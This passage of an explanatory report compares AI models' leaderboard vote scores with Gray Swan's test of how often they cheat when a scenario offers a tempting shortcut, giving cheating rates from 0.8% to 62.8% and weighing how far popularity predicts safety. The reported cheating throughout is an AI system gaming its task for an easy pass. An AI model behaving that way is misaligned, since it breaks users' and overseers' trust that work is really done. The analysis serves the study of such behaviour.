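|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1,513 ±9 | Too new | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1,506 ±6 | Among the highest | 4.1% |
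| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1,503 ±9 | Too new | 4.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | At most 1,475 | Among the highest | 50.9% |

Any link between votes and safety in these results depends on Grok 4.7, which was last on votes and cheated most. Among the other three models, Neon was the most popular and cheated about twice as often as the two Claude models, though their vote scores are too close to settle the order of the three.

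OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, the least of the 20 models in the test, and the next three were also OpenAI models. Yet OpenAI had no model among the 22 most popular on the text board in mid-November. Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen cheated in 18.6% of runs and its Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%, so a developer's popularity is a poor guide to how each of its models behaves.

The difference between the two safety measures is more surprising. Arena placed Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 together among its best models, while Gray Swan found that Grok cheated about twelve times as often. One possible reason is that Gray Swan's scenarios include a tempting shortcut, which many everyday tasks don't. The index also counts some failures that the cheating test leaves out, and the two companies may have run the models at different effort settings. Grok 4.7 could therefore behave well in most ordinary sessions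 and badly when cheating is easy.

Small differences on Gray Swan's test need the same caution as small differences in votes. Each of the 25 scenarios contributes up to 4 percentage points to the total, so a model that always cheats in one scenario and never in the others scores 4%. The gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and the Claude models could come from a single scenario, but Grok would have to cheat in at least 13 scenarios to score 50.9%.

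Four models are too few to establish whether popularity and safety go together. Even if votes had ranked all four in the same order as the cheating test, the match could have been chance, since unrelated rankings of four models agree completely once in 24 times. With vote scores for all 20 models that Gray Swan tested, a rank correlation of about 0.45 (where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation) would make chance an unlikely explanation. Even with a correlation of that size, a new model could well be popular and still cheat.
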